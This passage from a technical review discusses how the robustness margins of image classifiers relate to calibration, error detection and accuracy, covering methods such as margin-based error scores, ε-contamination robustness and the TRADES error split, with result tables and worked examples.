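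They were mainly interested in calibration, the match between a network's confidence (its top softmax probability) and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated network gives 100 predictions a confidence of 90% each, about 90 are correct. In the experiment, confidence also rose with robustness but exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for easily flipped images and close to zero for the most robust ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most fragile group was fairly well calibrated.

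The usual summary of this mismatch is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of images in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If half the predictions have 95% confidence and 93% accuracy, and the other half have 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, the error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

Qin and colleagues used the link to improve training. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability. Their version sets a separate target probability for each robustness group. After each pass through the training images, it lowers a group's target if confidence exceeds accuracy in the matching group of validation images. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

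| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 6.1 | 16.7 |
| Same smoothing for every image | 1.1 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Smoothing by robustness group | 0.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

The last column comes from a smaller network. A version that adjusted one target for all images reached 9.6 on those corrupted images, so separating the images by robustness produced most of the further improvement to 6.4. Accuracy hardly changed, which means the method made the network's confidence more realistic without correcting many of its labels.

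### Using the margin to find errors

In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) used the input margin as a score for detecting wrong predictions. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the median ℓ∞ margin was 0.000891 for correct predictions and 0.000167 for wrong ones. Both medians are less than a quarter of one pixel-intensity step (1/255), so an attacker could easily flip either kind of prediction, but the typical correct prediction was more than five times as far from the boundary as the typical wrong one.

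A large difference in medians doesn't show how much the margins of correct and wrong predictions overlap, or whether the margin predicts correctness better than softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation. Yan and Weng compared the two scores on the same networks, using AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection to measure how well each separates wrong predictions from correct ones.

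| Network | AUROC, margin | AUROC, softmax | False alarms, margin | False alarms, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | 0.959 | 0.937 | 14% | 34% |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 0.948 | 0.941 | 17% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.847 | 0.868 | 53% | 47% |

The margin was the better guide on CIFAR-10 but the worse one on ImageNet. On ImageNet, Yan and Weng's method beat other confidence scores only when their training method was combined with softmax, and only on some measures, although they write that it does so consistently. The 34% for the first network is uncertain because it varied by about 20 points between runs.

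All three networks had gone through this training, which treats correct and wrong predictions differently. If the network labels a training image correctly, it trains on a nearby image with a higher loss, which tends to push the boundary away. If it mislabels the image, it trains on a nearby image with a lower loss, so the mistake can stay close to the boundary. Ordinary adversarial training uses the higher loss in both cases. On the ResNet-18, it raised the median margin about fourfold for correct predictions and threefold for wrong ones, but AUROC stayed at about 0.83.

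Elsewhere in the same paper, adversarial training does improve error detection, from 0.926 to 0.955 on a WideResNet-28. But reversed adversarial training, which reduced margins on the ResNet-18, reached 0.950 on the WideResNet-28, so larger margins alone don't explain the improvement. Margins can be used to detect errors only if they differ between correct and wrong predictions, whatever their overall size.

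A rough estimate of the margin was enough to rank images by their risk of error. FAB, which searches for the nearest boundary, gave an AUROC of 0.963 on the WideResNet-28 and processed 18 images a second. A shortcut that divides the gap between two logits by the rate at which that gap closes in one direction gave 0.957 and processed 825 images a second, nearly as many as softmax. The shortcut would be a poor way to judge whether a particular image is stable at a given budget, which requires much more precision than ranking.

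### Why mistakes collect near the boundary

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, had already found that misclassified images tend to lie much closer to the boundary on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, after both ordinary and adversarial training. They suggest that this happens because the training loss penalises mistakes, so each round of training moves the boundary towards the misclassified images. Some of these images end up on the correct side, and the rest end up closer to the boundary than before. This explains the pattern for training images. It applies to test images, which don't affect training, only if they resemble training images that the network got wrong.

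Some images are also hard for anyone to classify. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) studies synthetic drawings of curves that either cross themselves or don't, for which researchers can estimate the distance to the *true* class boundary. About 53% of the misclassified drawings lay very close to that boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary ones. Many of the misclassified curves had a crossing that was hard to spot. If a slight change to an image would alter its correct class, an accurate classifier should also have a small margin there, and errors are more likely.

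Neither explanation covers a network that has learned the wrong feature. If it recognises huskies by the snow behind them, it may label a wolf in deep snow "husky" with a large margin. Searching for fragile predictions would miss this error, and checking the network's confidence might too. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that many systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed.

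### Altering the model instead of the image

In *Robustness quantification* (2025), Adrián Detavernier and Jasper De Bock of Ghent University ask how wrong the *model* could be before its prediction changed. They contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which tries to estimate how uncertain a prediction actually is. That is difficult when the training data are few or differ from the cases the model is later used on, for example because they come from another hospital. But one can work out how much error a prediction would tolerate without knowing how much error there is.

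Their method starts with a generative classifier, which learns a probability P(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a set of features f. The predicted class ĉ is the one with the highest probability for the features observed. They then consider a family of altered models around P. In ε-contamination, each altered model is a mixture

(1 − ε)·P + ε·Q

where Q may be any probability distribution at all. The robustness of the prediction is the smallest ε at which some model in the family no longer gives ĉ a clear lead.

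This sounds expensive to compute, but the worst Q is easy to identify. It puts all its probability on the observed features together with the closest rival class. If Δ is P(ĉ, f) minus the rival's probability, the two classes tie when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so

robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Suppose a medical classifier chooses between two diagnoses. For one patient, the joint probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, which give a robustness of about 0.0196. Another patient has an unusual combination of symptoms, with joint probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 and a robustness of about 0.0002. The model gives the leading diagnosis a probability of 75% in both cases, but the second prediction is about a hundred times less robust. A small error in the model matters more for the second patient because the model assigns a very low probability to that combination of symptoms.

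### Does accuracy rise with this kind of robustness?

In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) tested the score on naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that treat features as independent once the class is known. They trained the classifiers on 14 tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit applications, breast cancer and solar flares. They then ranked the test predictions from least to most robust, removed them one at a time in that order and recalculated the accuracy of the rest after each removal. If the score is good, wrong predictions are removed early and accuracy rises quickly.

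They summarised each curve by its average accuracy over all rejection rates and compared robustness with entropy, a standard uncertainty measure that is highest when all classes are equally likely. They also combined the two rankings as a weighted average, choosing the weight on the training data. Five of the 14 datasets show the range of results.

| Dataset | Entropy | Robustness (ε-contamination) | Combined |
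|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Solar flares (larger set) | 86.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Student results (Portuguese) | 89.0% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Heart scans (SPECT) | 94.6% | 57.4% | 94.6% |
| Poll on healthy ageing | 49.6% | 51.6% | 49.1% |

Entropy did better than robustness on 11 of the 14 datasets, and robustness was almost useless on the heart scans. A second version of robustness, which contaminates each part of the naive Bayes model separately, did better, beating entropy on six datasets.

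Detavernier and De Bock conclude that uncertainty and robustness complement each other. The table supports this for the simpler version of robustness, though the effect is modest. The combined ranking beat the better of its two parts on eight datasets, by at most 1.4 percentage points, but was 2.5 points worse on the ageing poll. With the second version, the combination beat both its parts on only four datasets. Some test sets are also so small that differences of a point or two are unreliable.

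Robustness may be more useful when the test data differ from the training data. In experiments with artificial data, Detavernier and De Bock found that their robustness scores still worked well with small training sets and shifted data, whereas the uncertainty scores got worse. They later extended the comparison to real datasets and to generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one probability model, and reported that robustness can outperform uncertainty both with and without a shift.

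The choice of ε-contamination doesn't seem essential. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, replaced it with two other ways of measuring the distance between distributions. The new scores still correlated with accuracy and were competitive with the earlier ones.

### How far this reaches towards image networks

An image network usually outputs only the probability of each class given the image. It is a discriminative classifier and has no estimate of how common the image itself is, so the formula for ε-contamination can't be applied. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, solve this by measuring how much the *ratios* between probabilities differ from one model to another. With p₁ and p₂ as the two highest class probabilities, the robustness of the prediction becomes

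(p₁ − p₂) / p₁

If the distance between the learned distribution and the true one is below this score, the network's label is guaranteed to also be the most probable label under the true distribution. The label may still be wrong for an individual case, because the most probable class isn't always the actual one. In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so a user can't check whether the condition holds.

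For a network that uses softmax, the score equals 1 − exp(−m), where m is the logit margin. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 therefore give a score of 1 − exp(−2), or about 0.865. The score ranks images in the same order as the logit margin, and scaling up the logits raises both. Lassance and De Bock warn that the score may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first.

In tests on 15 tabular datasets with several kinds of model, more robust predictions were more often correct. The robustness formula also applies to photographs, but these tests don't show how well it finds misclassified ones.

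Results on photographs also suggest caution about combining scores. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tried to improve error detection on a CIFAR-10 network by adding two scores to softmax confidence: entropy and the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. This lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881. The test covers only one network and measures distance to a class average, not to a decision boundary. Shin and Kim suggest that such failures occur because softmax confidence already contains the information about how well an image's features separate the classes, so a second score helps only if it adds different information.

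### Accurate networks and robust networks

All these results compare predictions within a single model. Comparing different networks can give the opposite pattern, since adversarial training usually makes predictions more stable but reduces test accuracy.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the TRADES training method in 2019, based it on a simple split of a network's error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

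Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network labels wrongly, and boundary error is the share of images that it labels correctly but not robustly. The 2021 WideResNet by Rebuffi and colleagues has a natural error of 12.67% and a boundary error of 26.60%, for a total of 39.27%. To lower boundary error, TRADES penalizes changes in the network's output near each training image.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with a line on which two classes alternate in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but its label never changes, so its robust error is also 50%.

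Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in 2020, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, that the classes in common image collections are much further apart than this. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.21, or 54 steps out of 255, while the usual budget is 8 steps. If all images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and stable for every change smaller than r. This is because an image that has moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other.

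This proves that a suitable classifier exists, but training may not find it. Applying the rule in the proof requires knowing where every image of each class lies, including images that nobody has collected yet. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off in practice to training methods that don't make networks smooth enough or whose robustness doesn't carry over well to new images. The argument also covers only images in the collection. An altered image may look like another class even if no photograph in the collection is nearby, as happened with some of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people.

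Even if accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict, networks with larger margins don't necessarily do better on new images. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found that in many cases input margins were an unreliable guide to which network would have the best test accuracy. A new measure that accounts for how real images vary generally predicted test accuracy better. Most ways of changing a photograph's pixels produce images that no camera would record, so distances in those directions may have little to do with performance on new photographs.

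Faulty training data can also alter margins. Mouton trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after corrupting some training images. Images with wrong labels had very small margins, which makes sense because a cat labelled "dog" is surrounded by other cats, and the boundary has to pass between it and them. Corrupting the pixels with random noise had a wider effect, as it also reduced the margins of the clean images.

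Margins can shrink while accuracy improves. Mickisch and colleagues measured margins throughout training and found that, after the first pass through the data, the average distance to the decision boundary fell along with the test error. Adversarial training largely prevented the drop in distance on the simple image datasets they tested.

A more robust network's scores don't necessarily separate right from wrong predictions better. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a training method may raise accuracy under attack and still produce scores that are a poor basis for deciding which predictions to accept. A developer has to test separately how well the scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

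### What to do with a low score

A label with a low score is usually still more likely to be right than wrong. The WideResNet-28 that Yan and Weng tested has an accuracy of 97.6%, so it makes about 240 errors in 10,000 images. A margin cutoff that catches 95% of these errors flags 228 errors and about 1,335 correct predictions, so roughly 85% of the flagged labels are right. The cutoff is useful because the predictions above it have an error rate of about 0.14%, compared with 2.4% for all predictions.

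The same procedure flags far more images on ImageNet. For the ResNet-50 with 77.3% accuracy, it flags about 6,260 of 10,000 images, and 3% of the remaining labels are still wrong. Softmax confidence flags about 5,820. A system that abstained this often would be of little use, so its developer would probably have to accept more errors or find a better network.

The choice between abstaining and sending the image to a person depends mainly on whether someone is available to judge it. A photo library can leave a picture unlabelled, but a hospital still has to diagnose the patient. Sending the case to a person works only if they can judge it independently of the network, and showing them the network's label first may influence their answer.

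A fuller check, with a stronger attack or an attempt at a formal proof, makes sense when the concern is an attacker or a small disturbance. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes a stricter system that tries to certify every prediction and, when it can't, rejects the image or alerts a person.

Developers also need labelled images to set the cutoff, preferably from the place where the system will operate. Gogulapati used 250 labelled images to try to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions. No cutoff met the target with the feature distance, either alone or combined with confidence and entropy. Developers have to set the cutoff separately for each network, as with fragile predictions.

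Predictions above the cutoff also need some checking, because a developer who reviews only low scores will never see the ones that are stable but wrong. The developer can estimate how many of these there are by having a person label a random sample of the accepted images.
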